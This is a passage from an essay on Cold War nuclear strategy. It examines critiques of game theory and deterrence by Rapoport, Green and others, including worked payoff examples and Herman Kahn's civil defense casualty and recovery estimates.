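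Their experiments gave some support to the view that people do not simply follow the individual calculation. Pairs of students played the game 300 times for money without being able to talk. By the end, according to Harding's account, more than half of the pairs of men were cooperating steadily, though pairs of women cooperated less. Some players kept cooperating at a loss while their partner defected, hoping the partner would start to cooperate, but these attempts failed about two and a half times as often as they succeeded. The students could lose a round and try again. An arms race allows something similar, since each year's budget is another round, but a government that waits while its enemy launches an all-out attack may have no second chance.

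The usual reply to Rapoport is that the paradox comes from mixing two questions: whether the game fits the players, and what each player should do if it does. In letters that Davis and Harding exchanged after the review, Morton Davis, a mathematician at City College in New York, wrote that the theory takes the players' attitudes as given, whether they are hostile, compassionate or a mixture. Whoever applies it must first decide "if the shoe fits". If two people care enough about each other to prefer mutual cooperation to a successful betrayal, their payoffs are different and they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If their payoffs are those of the dilemma, the advice to each player separately is clear. Taking a longer view does not always help either. In a footnote on vaccination, where each person may prefer to let everyone else get the vaccine, Aumann remarked that the trouble is selfishness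 rather than shortsightedness.

Davis had the stronger argument about the definition of rationality, since a player in a single prisoner's dilemma can tell what serves their own interest. But Rapoport's example still undermines a common argument about deterrence, that two governments will avoid disaster because both are rational. Rational players in a prisoner's dilemma do not avoid it, so a strategist must also show that the governments are playing a different game.

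Rapoport's own proposal also required knowing what Soviet leaders wanted. He hoped that adversaries could move from a game, in which each tries to outwit the other, to a debate, in which each tries to understand the other's view before trying to change it. *Management Science* published a version of this proposal with a critical response, *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961). The critic accepted the proposal for disputes between individuals when its assumptions held, but doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wished to resolve their conflict or had a similar psychology. The critic added that national leaders have to answer to constituents who will criticize every move.

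### The strategists' defense

Zagare lists both Rapoport and Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, as leading game theorists who reacted against the strategic use of game models. Two prominent strategists reviewed Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience*, Schelling in the *American Economic Review* in December 1964 and Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1965. Rapoport answered Brennan in the same issue with *The Sources of Anguish*.

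Brennan had estimated in the same year that his institute's reports almost never discussed game theory. If that was typical, the strategists could hardly have been misusing it. Rapoport had nearly conceded that the mathematicians were not misusing it either. In a passage that Harding quotes, he wrote that inflated hopes for game theory in military science usually came from the military profession and its fringes, not from game theorists.

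Brennan's estimate is a good defense against the charge that strategists relied on formal game theory, but it is less helpful against the measurement objection, because an analyst can need an interval scale without mentioning game theory. Ellsberg's critical risk, (N − F)/(N − S), is a ratio of two differences between Soviet payoffs, so it has no meaning if the payoffs only rank the outcomes. Estimating how many surviving bombers would deter an attack raises a similar problem, because the answer depends on how Soviet leaders would weigh a given level of destruction against what they hoped to gain.

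Schelling offered a different defense that claimed less. In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's *Conflict and Defense*, Schelling (1963) wrote that neither business firms nor nations at war are single-minded calculators, and that a model that treats them this way is abstract and incomplete. But he also thought that Boulding might have analyzed deterrence, intimidation, limited war and surrender if he had written down the payoffs in his model of war, as he had in his model of an arms race. A theorist who has to enter a payoff for surrender must at least consider what would make an enemy prefer it to further fighting, and can do this without measuring anything.

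Schelling's own practice was in keeping with this. According to War on the Rocks, he read Luce and Raiffa's textbook eagerly, but Tomas Rangil describes him as not very versed in the formal theory, and the games in his work are mostly small tables with two choices for each side. Even Green, who repeated the measurement objection, thought Schelling's version of game theory more impressive than the formal one. In a preface written in 1980, Schelling admitted he had been wrong to hope that game theorists would turn toward practical applications. Most had stayed at the mathematical frontier, and journals for policy makers still made little explicit use of even the most elementary theory, apart from words such as "payoffs".

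Rapoport wrote in *Two-Person Game Theory*, a textbook of the 1960s, that game theory had "insuperable limitations" as a guide to rational decision in conflicts, but that it could be a source of insight, much as psychology is. Schelling could have accepted most of that. They differed more about what to study. After a conference at Michigan in October 1959, Schelling told his hosts that he might not completely share the spirit of their new center for research on conflict, because he thought it important to study how military policy could serve peace.

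Harding noticed that Rapoport's modesty about game theory also limited what he himself could argue from it. Much of *Strategy and Conscience* is a plea for the United States and the Soviet Union to tolerate each other's systems, and Harding, who was sympathetic, found that the preceding chapters on game theory contributed nothing to it. Rapoport had not claimed that they did, but readers therefore had to judge his political proposals, like those of the strategists, on other evidence.

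### Results that need only a ranking

A strategist might try to avoid the problem of measuring payoffs by using only results that do not require measurement. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player only needs to compare outcomes as better or worse, so the conclusion is the same whether the worst outcome is slightly bad or catastrophic.

Such results depend on getting the ranking right, and small changes to it matter. Schelling opened his review of Boulding by observing that people had recently applied the prisoner's dilemma to preemptive attack, to cheating on a test ban, and to Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which a hunter must choose between helping the others catch a stag and running after a hare. But a hunter who values a share of the stag more than a hare would rather cooperate as long as the others do, unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma. The table below shows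 four possible rankings for two nuclear powers from A's side, with B's ranking the same in reverse.

| A's ranking, best to worst | Game | Equilibria without chance |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks alone, both wait, both attack, B attacks alone | Prisoner's dilemma | Both attack |
| Both wait, A attacks alone, both attack, B attacks alone | Stag hunt | Both wait, or both attack |
| A attacks alone, both wait, B attacks alone, both attack | Chicken | One attacks and the other waits |
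| Both wait, A attacks alone, B attacks alone, both attack | No common name | Both wait |

Each game in the middle two rows differs from the prisoner's dilemma only by a swap of two neighboring outcomes. The last row has both swaps, which makes waiting the best choice whatever the other side does. A strategist can therefore derive war or peace without measuring anything, by deciding whether a government would rather attack or wait if its enemy is going to wait, and which it would prefer if its enemy is going to attack.

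These are still judgments about what another government wants, but evidence can inform them, which it cannot do for the value of C. A might prefer attacking alone to peace if it could destroy B's bombers and missiles on the ground, but that preference is much harder to believe if enough of them would survive to devastate A. Research such as Wohlstetter's can show how many weapons would survive, though not what the leaders would conclude from that.

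Schelling's argument about burning bridges also needs only a ranking of outcomes, since in Chicken B would rather give way than collide, however bad the collision. The strategist Herman Kahn described the same tactic for a driver, who could tear off the steering wheel and throw it away in full view of the other car. Rapoport replied, in a remark Simpson quotes, that more than "the two imbeciles' lives" are at stake in the global version. His reply also points to a gap in the claim that the tactic guarantees victory, since both drivers may throw away their steering wheels at the same moment and then be certain to crash.

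The argument for burning bridges also assumes that B is certain of what A has done. Nuclear threats were rarely so convincing, and once B has doubts, the sizes of the payoffs matter again. With the payoffs used earlier, B should give way if it thinks the chance that A is committed is greater than 1/C. The worse the collision, the less believable a threat has to be, so an American promise to fight for West Berlin could work even if Moscow thought it was probably a bluff. But if Moscow saw a 2 percent chance that the promise was genuine, that would be enough with C at 100 and far too little with C at 10.

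## Rapoport on whether strategic analysis is neutral about values

In the second half of *Strategy and Conscience*, Rapoport argued that anyone who analyzes the Cold War as a contest of strategy has already taken a moral position. He would have objected even if an analyst had solved the measurement problem and knew the right Soviet payoffs.

Many social scientists of the time disagreed. They thought a scientist's job was to show how to reach a given goal, and that others should choose the goal. Kopelman, in *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, quotes an autobiographical sketch in which Rapoport described the growing opposition to this view in the 1950s and 1960s. Rapoport objected that the view excused scientists from asking who had set the goals and for what purpose.

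Rapoport had also worked with the future Cold War opponent, as a liaison officer in Alaska between the American and Soviet air forces during the Second World War. American pilots flew combat and transport planes to Fairbanks, Soviet pilots flew them on toward the front, and Rapoport gave instructions in Russian from the control tower.

### Fights, games and debates

Rapoport divided conflicts into three kinds, which gave *Fights, Games, and Debates* its title. In a fight, as Kopelman summarizes it, each side reacts to the other without planning or calculation. In a game, both sides pursue their goals rationally, within rules that limit their means. In a debate, each side tries to change how the other thinks rather than eliminate or outwit it.

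A single conflict can be a fight, a game and a debate. In a crisis over West Berlin, soldiers at a checkpoint might return fire without orders, a government might plan a blockade to force a concession, or diplomats might come to understand why the other side feared a rearmed Germany. Rapoport thought the strategists noticed only planned moves like the blockade. He argued that by treating the Cold War as a game, they ruled out in advance the possibility that the opponent could be persuaded or trusted.

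He was only partly right about trust. Take the prisoner's dilemma between two nuclear states, with 4 for attacking alone, 3 if both wait, 2 if both attack and 1 for being attacked while waiting. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will wait. A's average payoffs are then

waiting: 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

attacking: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 2.

Attacking is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so even complete trust in B gives A no reason to wait. But if A would rather have peace than a successful attack, the 3 and the 4 change places and the game becomes the stag hunt:

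waiting: 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1

attacking: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2.

Now A should wait if *p* is greater than one half, so the decision depends on trust. A theorist can therefore study trust within a game. But an analyst who picks the prisoner's dilemma has made trust irrelevant to the choice before looking at any evidence about the other government.

Rapoport's point about persuasion is stronger. Players in a game can change what their opponent expects, which is the subject of much of Schelling's work, but they cannot change what the opponent wants, because the payoffs are fixed at the start. If Soviet leaders came to care less about Berlin, the analyst would have to write a new payoff table, and the old one would not show why their aims had changed or what might change them again.

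Rapoport believed that American conduct could help to change Soviet aims. Schelling's 1964 review quoted a passage from Rapoport's book about actions that could "induce a reorientation in thinking about international relations", according to Amadae in *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*. Schelling objected that Rapoport wanted to "redefine rationality" so that cooperating would count as rational even where each side's incentives favored the opposite. He also thought it would be foolish to assume that others will act from conscience. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Soviet aims were fixed, and neither man could settle that question with game theory.

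### The argument from conscience

Rapoport had distinguished strategy from ethics some years earlier, in *The Scientific Approach to Ethics and its Consequences* (1956), a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He defined an ethical system as a set of general rules for making choices, and held that rules that were purely a means to some strictly defined goal would instead make up a strategy.

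In *Strategy and Conscience*, Rapoport expressed the conflict through an image of chess in which the pieces stand for the populations of the United States and the Soviet Union. Kopelman quotes him: "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls". Such a player would realize that the white and black pieces have more in common with each other than with the people moving them, and would stop caring who won.

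His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A strategist takes a goal as given and judges every action only by how well it serves that goal.
2. A person of conscience follows some rules even when breaking them would serve the goal better.
3. Nuclear strategists treat the people of both countries as pieces, whose deaths matter only for their effect on the result.
4. Anyone who sees those people as living souls will refuse to treat them that way.
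5. So nobody can think as a nuclear strategist and act from conscience at the same time.
6. A method that requires people to set conscience aside is not neutral about values.

The definitions of strategy and conscience do not conflict by themselves. A lawyer can plan carefully to win a case and still refuse to hide evidence. In his talk, Rapoport himself counted law, medicine, business and the military among the professions that have an ethics. In game theory terms, conscience rules out some options, and the strategist chooses among the rest.

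Whether strategists treat people as chess pieces depends on what they are trying to achieve. Chess players value their pieces only as a means of winning, but a planner may want to prevent a war because of the people it would kill. Wohlstetter's worry about exposed bombers makes at least as much sense to someone who thinks of cities as full of people as to someone who does not.

Even so, the argument is partly right. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to kill very large numbers of people, most of whom have no say in whether their government attacks. Someone whose conscience forbids making that threat cannot adopt deterrence, however good its goals. Rapoport's conclusion holds for that person, but not for someone who thinks the threat is permissible because it makes the killing less likely. These two people disagree about whether one may threaten what it would be wrong to do, and the image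 of the chess pieces does not settle that.

Rapoport also objected to the strategists' influence on everyone else. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he accused them of trying to restore war as "a normal event among civilized nations", as it had been for the military theorists of eighteenth-century Europe. He granted that they might have decent feelings in private, but he thought "realism" and "tough-mindedness" had become so fashionable that people could promote game theory as a useful science.

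Amadae extends this to education, arguing that students of game theory learn that it is irrational to act from conscience, and that institutions that expect selfishness may end up producing it. This could be true, but testing it would mean comparing people who had studied the theory with similar people who had not. Rapoport's experiments showed that people need not behave as the theory prescribes for a single round, but they did not test whether learning the theory makes people behave worse.

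In a memoir quoted by Kopelman, Rapoport wrote that he had tried to criticize the strategists on their own terms, but could no longer avoid the moral issues once the United States began air strikes on North Vietnam. In March 1965 he helped organize the first teach-in, a night of lectures and seminars at the University of Michigan that drew about 3,000 students.

### Players who care about each other

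In his 1970 exchange with Harding, Morton Davis responded to the charge that game theory has values built into it. He compared the game theorist to the Cheshire cat in *Alice in Wonderland*, who would not recommend a road until Alice told him where she wanted to go. Davis and Harding agreed that the theory is not meant to recommend being competitive. Davis added that a game is zero-sum because its players are competitive, not the other way around.

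A small change to the prisoner's dilemma supports Davis. Suppose A counts each unit of B's payoff as worth *w* units of its own, so that *w* is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who cares equally about both. If B waits, A does better by waiting when

3 + 3*w* > 4 + *w*,

and if B attacks, A does better by waiting when

1 + 4*w* > 2 + 2*w*.

Both conditions come to *w* > 1/2. The same mathematics that told a selfish A to attack now tells a sufficiently generous A to wait, whatever B does. (The calculation assumes that the two countries' payoffs can be compared on one scale, which is even harder to justify than measuring one country's payoffs.)

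Harding accepted that game theorists do not intend to give moral advice, but replied that a theory can still conceal moral assumptions by limiting the behavior it considers. Nearly all of game theory's examples involved simple self-interest, and he thought it neglected conflicts in which the players learn from each other and revise what they want, as happens in almost any stable and honest marriage. He cited Mary Parker Follett, who had called this "constructive conflict". Davis's book mentioned that preferences may change during play, but Harding said it treated this as a difficulty and offered no solution.

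In the example's terms, Harding was describing players whose *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.7 because of how the other side has behaved. A theorist could add a rule for how *w* changes, but would have to take it from psychology or history.

Harding had made the related point in his review that people often regret harming an opponent without harming them any less. A player with *w* at 0.4 would attack just as a player with *w* at 0 would, and an observer who saw only the choice could not tell them apart. But the difference might matter a great deal after the attack, when the two sides had to decide whether to make peace.

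Davis was right that the mathematics doesn't require selfish players, but Harding was right about how people used it. An analyst who leaves *w* at 0 out of habit is assuming that Soviet and American leaders are selfish, and should defend that assumption like any other.

### Brodie on moral distaste

Bernard Brodie, who worked at RAND, answered the moral critics in *Morals and Strategy* (1964), whose subtitle includes the phrase "Distinguishing Virtue from Ignorance". He complained that the country's intellectual and moral leaders looked down on people who worked on national defense, as if they had betrayed their intellectual heritage. He argued that moral distaste does not remove the choices a government faces. For instance, the Air Force had to decide where to base its bombers whether or not anyone studied the question.

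Brodie's article also mentioned the fire raids on Tokyo, which killed about 100,000 people. The raids took place before anyone had written a theory of nuclear deterrence, so governments can kill civilians on a huge scale without the help of deterrence theorists.

Peter Ritner, a writer whom Brodie had quoted at length, protested that Brodie had made him represent idle intellectuals who disdain RAND's methods while enjoying the security those methods provide. In their letters in *Morals and Strategy*, Ritner denied any distaste for RAND. He said his point had been that rulers rarely understand systematic advice, as Plato and Machiavelli had found. He asked how far Brodie's and Herman Kahn's methods could ever influence the thinking of President Johnson, Charles de Gaulle or the Soviet leader Mikhail Suslov.

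Brodie replied in a few lines that distaste for such work was "not a sin, nor even blameworthy", and that the passage he had quoted needed no explanation. He did not answer Ritner's question, which was a serious one for deterrence because a threat that looks convincing to an analyst in Santa Monica is useful only if people like Suslov understand it in roughly the same way.

A 1964 review of *Strategy and Conscience* in *Science* framed the dispute as one between two ethics. This is fairer than contrasting cold reason with feeling, because Brodie also had a moral position. He could say that a government's advisers are responsible for what happens if it is badly prepared, and that keeping one's own conscience clear does not protect anyone. Rapoport could answer that people are also responsible for the threats they help to make. But if both positions are ethical, the strategists could not claim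 to have left values to others.

Brodie later conceded a point to the critics, writing in *War and Politics* (1973) that the morality of acts of war was "not a popular subject" among officers, their civilian associates or writers on strategy. In the passage, which Burke quotes, Brodie said officers tended to call the subject irrelevant or to fall back on "some convenient sophistry".

They did not always avoid it. The National War College reprinted *Chicken a la Kahn* (1965), Rapoport's attack on Kahn's book about escalation, for use in its courses. In 1973, the year of Brodie's complaint, Morton Kaplan edited *Strategic thinking and its moral implications*, a collection with essays by both Green and his critics.

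### What the analyst decides before calculating

Davis's defense covers only the steps after an analyst has written down the game. The analyst first has to decide who the players are, what they can do and which outcomes to distinguish, and these decisions can favor one policy over another even if every later step is correct.

In a game between Washington and Moscow, the people of West Berlin appear, if at all, as something one government may win or lose, not as players. That may be reasonable in a study of when the two governments would go to war, but it leaves out what the Berliners would accept. This is the sound part of Rapoport's image of the chess pieces. Similarly, an analyst who gives each side only the options of attacking and waiting cannot discover that an offer to negotiate would have been better than either.

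The same is true of systems analysis, which may involve no game at all. Hitch's list of its elements began with an objective and ended with a criterion for choosing, and neither comes from the calculations. Wohlstetter's team compared basing systems by the dollar cost of destroying Soviet industrial targets, so the deaths of people living near the factories did not count against any system. That criterion suited the Air Force's question, but deciding whether the United States should plan to attack those targets at all would have required a different study.

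Green went further and accused the strategists of using their standing as experts to hide such political choices. But an analyst can make these choices openly and test how much the results depend on them. Wohlstetter's team had varied the number of Soviet bombs in its comparison of basing systems. It could also have repeated the comparison with a limit on civilian deaths and shown the Air Force whether the same system still ranked first.

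## Green on Herman Kahn's casualty figures

Green's main example of politics presented as expertise was the work of Herman Kahn, a physicist who had spent ten years at RAND. Green attacked Kahn in "Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence" (*Dissent*, 1964) and followed it with a book on deterrence theory, *Deadly Logic* (1966). His target was Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of lectures at Princeton. The book sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's work. Kahn's claims about surviving a nuclear war drew on a RAND report on civil defense, R-322-RC.

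### The civil defense study

RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) covered shelters, fallout and economic recovery. The team hoped to show that civil defense could give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving a nuclear attack as a nation. They also hoped to show that a country able to survive would have more freedom of action in its foreign policy, because an enemy would be more likely to believe its threats.

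Kahn summarized the study for Congress in June 1959, in hearings published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). About 20 professionals had worked on it for an average of four months. They had to estimate the size of the attack, the number of deaths, the genetic damage from radiation, and how quickly the economy would recover.

To estimate economic recovery, the team imagined the United States as two countries. The A country was the 50 to 100 largest cities, and the B country was everything else, with well over 100 million people. The team estimated that if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could rebuild it in about ten years.

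Kahn told the committee that moderate civil defense, combined with reasonable military programs, should protect about half the population with high confidence, another quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence. He said the economy could return to half its prewar level within a year and might recover fully in 5 to 15 years. Genetic damage might last a thousand years, he said, but in any one generation it should add only a fraction to the normal number of birth defects.

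These recovery times imply rapid growth. An economy at half its prewar level after one year must grow about 19 percent a year to recover fully in the next four years, or about 5 percent a year to recover in the next fourteen. At 2 percent, recovery would take 35 years. Kahn could cite one real recovery, that of the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The Soviet Union said the war had destroyed about a third of its wealth, and Kahn believed it had made good the damage by 1951. Replacing that loss in six years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, so his range was not absurd, but the Soviet Union had not had to rebuild on land covered with fallout.

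In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn put deaths and recovery times side by side in a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". These are four of its rows.

| Dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn argued that nuclear wars could differ enormously, so it was worth preparing for the less terrible ones. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* quotes him as writing that, with adequate preparations, a war would not rule out "normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants.

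### Chosen numbers

Green objected that Kahn had not studied nuclear war or civil defense during one, because neither had ever happened. He wrote that most of Kahn's factors and ratios were "entirely figments of his imagination", and that anyone free to choose such numbers could prove anything. Blackett had made a similar complaint about missing data, but Green applied it to particular estimates.

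Green was too harsh about the physical figures. The government had tested many nuclear weapons, and at the same hearings a Defense Department scientist, Frank Shelton, said that brick apartment buildings would collapse at 7 miles from a ten-megaton explosion and at a little over 3 miles from a one-megaton explosion. The Hoover Institution defends Kahn on these grounds, noting that he applied data from the government's extensive experiments to many kinds of war.

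But a death toll also depends on how many bombs arrive, where they explode, and how many people have reached shelter. Bomb tests cannot supply those numbers. The enemy would decide the first two, and the third depends on how millions of frightened people would behave. Green added that Kahn's estimates of the explosive power each side might deliver, though meant to be pessimistic, were already out of date by 1964.

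The economic estimates had even less support. Green was astonished by the assumption that an industrial economy is "in no way an organic phenomenon", so that the country could lose any part of it without serious harm to the rest. Kahn had defended this assumption before Congress against what he described as the common view that a society, like a body, dies when it loses a vital organ. Many experts had thought the same about international trade before the First World War, he said, but countries had survived without it. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that an economy must collapse, but it does not show that a country could rebuild its largest cities in ten years. Kahn told the committee that "we have no faith in that calculation", that nobody knew how to make it, and that he could not say whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

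### From 2 million to 90 million

Green complained that Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 to 90 million, and that Kahn hardly ever repeated a figure. Taken alone, this is a weak objection. A surprise attack on cities would kill far more people than an attack on bomber bases after an evacuation, so using one figure for both would be a mistake. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post that defends Kahn, makes this point about the table, in which recovery times vary by a factor of 100.

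Green's more serious charge was that readers could not tell which assumptions led to which figure, and a range like this is useful only if they can. He called the analysis "non-replicable" because he saw no principle behind Kahn's choice of data in any given case. Another team could repeat the arithmetic but would have no rule for choosing the same inputs, so it could not check the result. Green also found that neither the book nor the RAND report had the references normally expected of scholarly work, and he thought Kahn's estimates of genetic damage were far too optimistic.

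Kahn had partly conceded the point about documentation. His *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958) proposed a civil defense program costing about $500 million. In a note to his written statement for Congress, he called the dollar figures "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He was prepared to defend them as a citizen and taxpayer, but as an analyst he had to admit the documentation was incomplete.

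The table has a similar problem. Recovery takes one year for every 2 million dead in the first two rows and one year for every 1.6 million in the last two. Nothing in the study would produce such a regular pattern. Kahn's testimony also contradicts the pairing of deaths with recovery times. He told Congress that rebuilding would take about ten years if Americans evacuated their largest cities before an attack destroyed them. Very few people would die in that case, yet the table pairs a ten-year recovery with 20 million dead. The last row is even stranger, because its 160 million dead would have been almost nine-tenths of the American population in 1960.

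### What happens when everything goes wrong at once

Green's best evidence was a passage he quoted from Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*. In it, Kahn wrote that his team had not looked at how the effects it studied interacted, and that this was perhaps the most important gap of all. He was confident that the United States or the Soviet Union could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties "if they occurred by themselves", but if they all happened together, "one cannot help but have some doubts".

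A small example shows how much this can matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose a country of 100 million people grows enough food for 180 million. Analysts study three effects of a war separately:

- Fallout ruins 40 percent of the harvest. That leaves food for 108 million people, so nobody starves.
- The destruction of oil refineries leaves farmers short of fuel and cuts the harvest by 40 percent. Again there is food for 108 million, and nobody starves.
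- Bombs kill 20 million people, and the loss of workers cuts the harvest by 20 percent. There is food for 144 million and only 80 million people left to eat it.

Adding the three results gives 20 million dead. But if all three happen in the same war, and each reduces what the others have left, the harvest will feed

180 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 52 million people.

About 28 million of the 80 million survivors starve, so the total is 48 million dead instead of 20 million. Each of the three estimates was exactly right. More research on fallout or refineries alone would not have revealed the error, because the spare food could cover any one of the three losses but not all of them together.

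Interactions can also make a war less deadly than the separate estimates suggest. Some people killed by blast would otherwise have died from fallout, so adding the two death tolls counts them twice. An analyst who has not studied the interactions may not know whether the total is too high or too low, and so can't simply add a safety margin. Kahn thought his calculations were more likely to be too low than too high, because they left out any effects the team had overlooked.

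Kahn's own testimony contains an interaction much like the one in the example. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. Kahn suggested grading food by how contaminated it was. The cleanest would go to children and pregnant women, more contaminated grades to other adults, and the worst to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before they developed bone cancer. He expected a rapid recovery only because he thought people would eat the contaminated food. If they refused, the country would either run short of food or have to divert effort from rebuilding to finding cleaner food.

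Kahn recounted that a senior Atomic Energy Commission official asked him how much more people would pay for the second-best grade of food than for the third. Kahn guessed 5 or 10 cents a quart, and the official thought at least $50. Their answers differed by a factor of at least 500, and the recovery estimate depended on this kind of judgment.

Kahn told Congress that he believed, "moderately strongly", that interactions would probably not be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was considering. He was certain they would be very important in a larger attack. He gave no calculation for either view. This omission is hard to excuse by the standards of his own profession. An earlier RAND paper by Kahn and Irwin Mann, which he quoted in his statement, explained that analysts often cannot study a piece of equipment without its surroundings, and that "the art of systems analysis is born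 of this fact".

Later government research supported Green on the importance of what Kahn had left out. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the effects nobody can calculate in advance are at least as important as the ones people try to quantify. But it also said, in a chapter that Atomic Archive reproduces, that even a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favorable circumstances. Much would depend on whether the survivors could organize themselves, which an analyst cannot work out by counting factories.

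### Kahn's defense of explicit guesses

Kahn had asked for criticism of this kind. His *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), adapted from the opening of his second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, complained that critics mostly objected to anyone writing about nuclear war at all. He was surprised that they did not work harder on the "obvious methodological problems" in the analysts' work. He wanted to ask those who disliked the cold rationality of RAND and his own Hudson Institute, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?"

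In the preface to *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn had defended the use of numbers. He agreed that calculations deserved suspicion, but argued that an analysis without numbers could be just as misleading. He also argued that only numbers could communicate even an intuition with any accuracy. "Many would die" could mean 2 million or 100 million, and a reader who disagrees with a stated figure at least knows what to dispute. Kahn admitted that numbers might give "an appearance of great certainty", and said he had tried to prevent this by often using words such as "might" and "about".

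Kahn's testimony contains a good example of a guess hidden in words. Fifty-two Nobel laureates had signed a statement that nations would cease to exist if they did not renounce force. Kahn objected that they had written "cease to exist" rather than "suffer damage". They had in effect estimated that a war would destroy everything, but because they gave no figures, nobody could ask which attack they had in mind or how they had calculated its effects.

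The case of strontium-90 shows how measurement can correct an explicit estimate. Before weapons tests spread fallout, Kahn said, scientists would probably have predicted about ten times too much strontium in human bones. If they had also added a safety factor of ten, they would have expected a problem a hundred times worse than the real one and talked of abandoning agriculture. Measurements after the tests showed how much strontium actually passed from grass through cows and milk into people. But no one could measure how quickly a country recovers from a nuclear war without fighting one, so stating the estimate as "ten years" did not make it easier to correct.

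A poor estimate can be good enough for a decision that does not depend on its exact value. Kahn thought inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives in a war. At the lower figure, his $500 million program would cost $25 per life saved. If the chance of war was only 1 percent, the expected cost would be $2,500 per life, and if Kahn had also overestimated the number saved by a factor of ten, it would still be only $25,000. Someone could therefore reject every row of his table and still support buying radiation meters and marking out fallout shelters.

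This reasoning assumes that civil defense does not make war more likely. Suppose a war would kill 70 million people without the program and 50 million with it. If the program raised the chance of war from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, expected deaths would stay the same, at 700,000, and any larger increase in the chance of war would increase expected deaths. Kahn argued that civil defense would make a strong foreign policy more rational by reducing the risks, though he was not sure it would make such a policy more likely. He hoped it would deter Soviet provocations. But a government that trusted the table might also take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

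That decision depends heavily on whether the country would recover in ten years or not at all, which in turn depends on the interactions that Kahn's team never studied. The table omits Kahn's "might" and "about", and a president reading it in a crisis could not tell which figures came from bomb tests and which from intuition. Green also noticed that Kahn had never analyzed disarmament or surrender the way he analyzed civil defense, although surrender was "surely one simple way of surviving".

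## Green on rational governments, laboratory bargaining and expert authority

Green thought that even the careful theorists assumed, without ever testing it, that governments act rationally, so better numbers would not have satisfied him. His 1964 article set out how much they were assuming, then attacked the experiments and expert authority that made the assumption look safe.

### What deterrence asks of governments

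Green started from a description of ordinary rationality by the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout, and argued that deterrence theory asks for more. Together, the conditions are:

- Leaders see their situation roughly as it is, including what the enemy has and intends.
- They choose means that suit their ends, whatever their emotions or ideology.
- Their ends are the ones that deterrence theory gives them, and no others get in the way.
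- An outside analyst sees the situation much as they do, and so can tell what would deter them.
- All this is true of most decision-makers, most of the time, in every major nuclear power.

No theorist, Green complained, had published evidence that predicting such behavior was any better than tossing a coin.

Green thought recent history contradicted the idea that a government has a single set of ends. Even at its most rational, he wrote, the American government was a battlefield between rival ideas of the national interest. The economist Alexander Field gives an example in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014). In June 1958 General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, complained that talk of restraint in nuclear war would "delight the Kremlin". Two years later he supported a plan to strike Soviet airfields and missile sites while sparing the cities. Field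 attributes the change to the Navy's new Polaris submarines. They were almost invulnerable, but their missiles were only accurate enough to hit cities, so a plan aimed at military targets gave the Air Force a job that the Navy could not do.

Green also doubted that leaders were well informed, and pointed to the "missile gap". John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was far ahead. According to Field, American intelligence concluded in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had four operational intercontinental missiles.

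These examples barely weaken the simplest claim about deterrence, that a government will not launch an all-out attack if it expects ruin in return. A general who wants a bigger budget can still fear retaliation, and so can a president who overestimates the enemy's missiles. Schelling later wrote, in a passage Field quotes, that people who say irrationality spoils deterrence ought to mean "only particular brands of it". A leader who panics, or who wrongly believes the enemy cannot hit back, is dangerous, but one who is merely timid or muddled may be quite easy to deter.

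The plan that White came to support required much more. With American missiles on the way, Soviet leaders would have had to recognize that the attack was sparing their cities, even though many military targets were only a few miles from a city. They would then have had to respond with the same restraint. Nearly every condition on the list would have had to hold in the middle of a nuclear war, and Green was right to ask for evidence that it would.

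In one respect Green asked for too little, because governments that are rational "most of the time" could still start a nuclear war. Suppose each of two governments has a 1 percent chance per year of making a mistake that starts one. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 55 percent. If each government's yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the chance over 40 years is still about 8 percent.

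The theorists had some reason to think that nuclear weapons would simplify what governments wanted. As *Deterrence Now* (2003) explains, the weapons seemed to force a set of overriding preferences on everyone, which gave a theory of rational decisions a convenient starting point. A government may care about prestige, ideology and budgets, but it can enjoy none of them after an all-out war. This fairly answers the doubt about governments' goals, though nuclear weapons do not make leaders better informed.

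Glenn Snyder, a political scientist who wrote on deterrence, offered another answer, that responsibility for the national interest makes leaders more disciplined and cautious. Green rejected this view, which he thought treated the outlook of postwar liberals as the only possible one. It implied that even Barry Goldwater, a hard-line senator then seeking the presidency, would have to reason as liberals did once he was in office.

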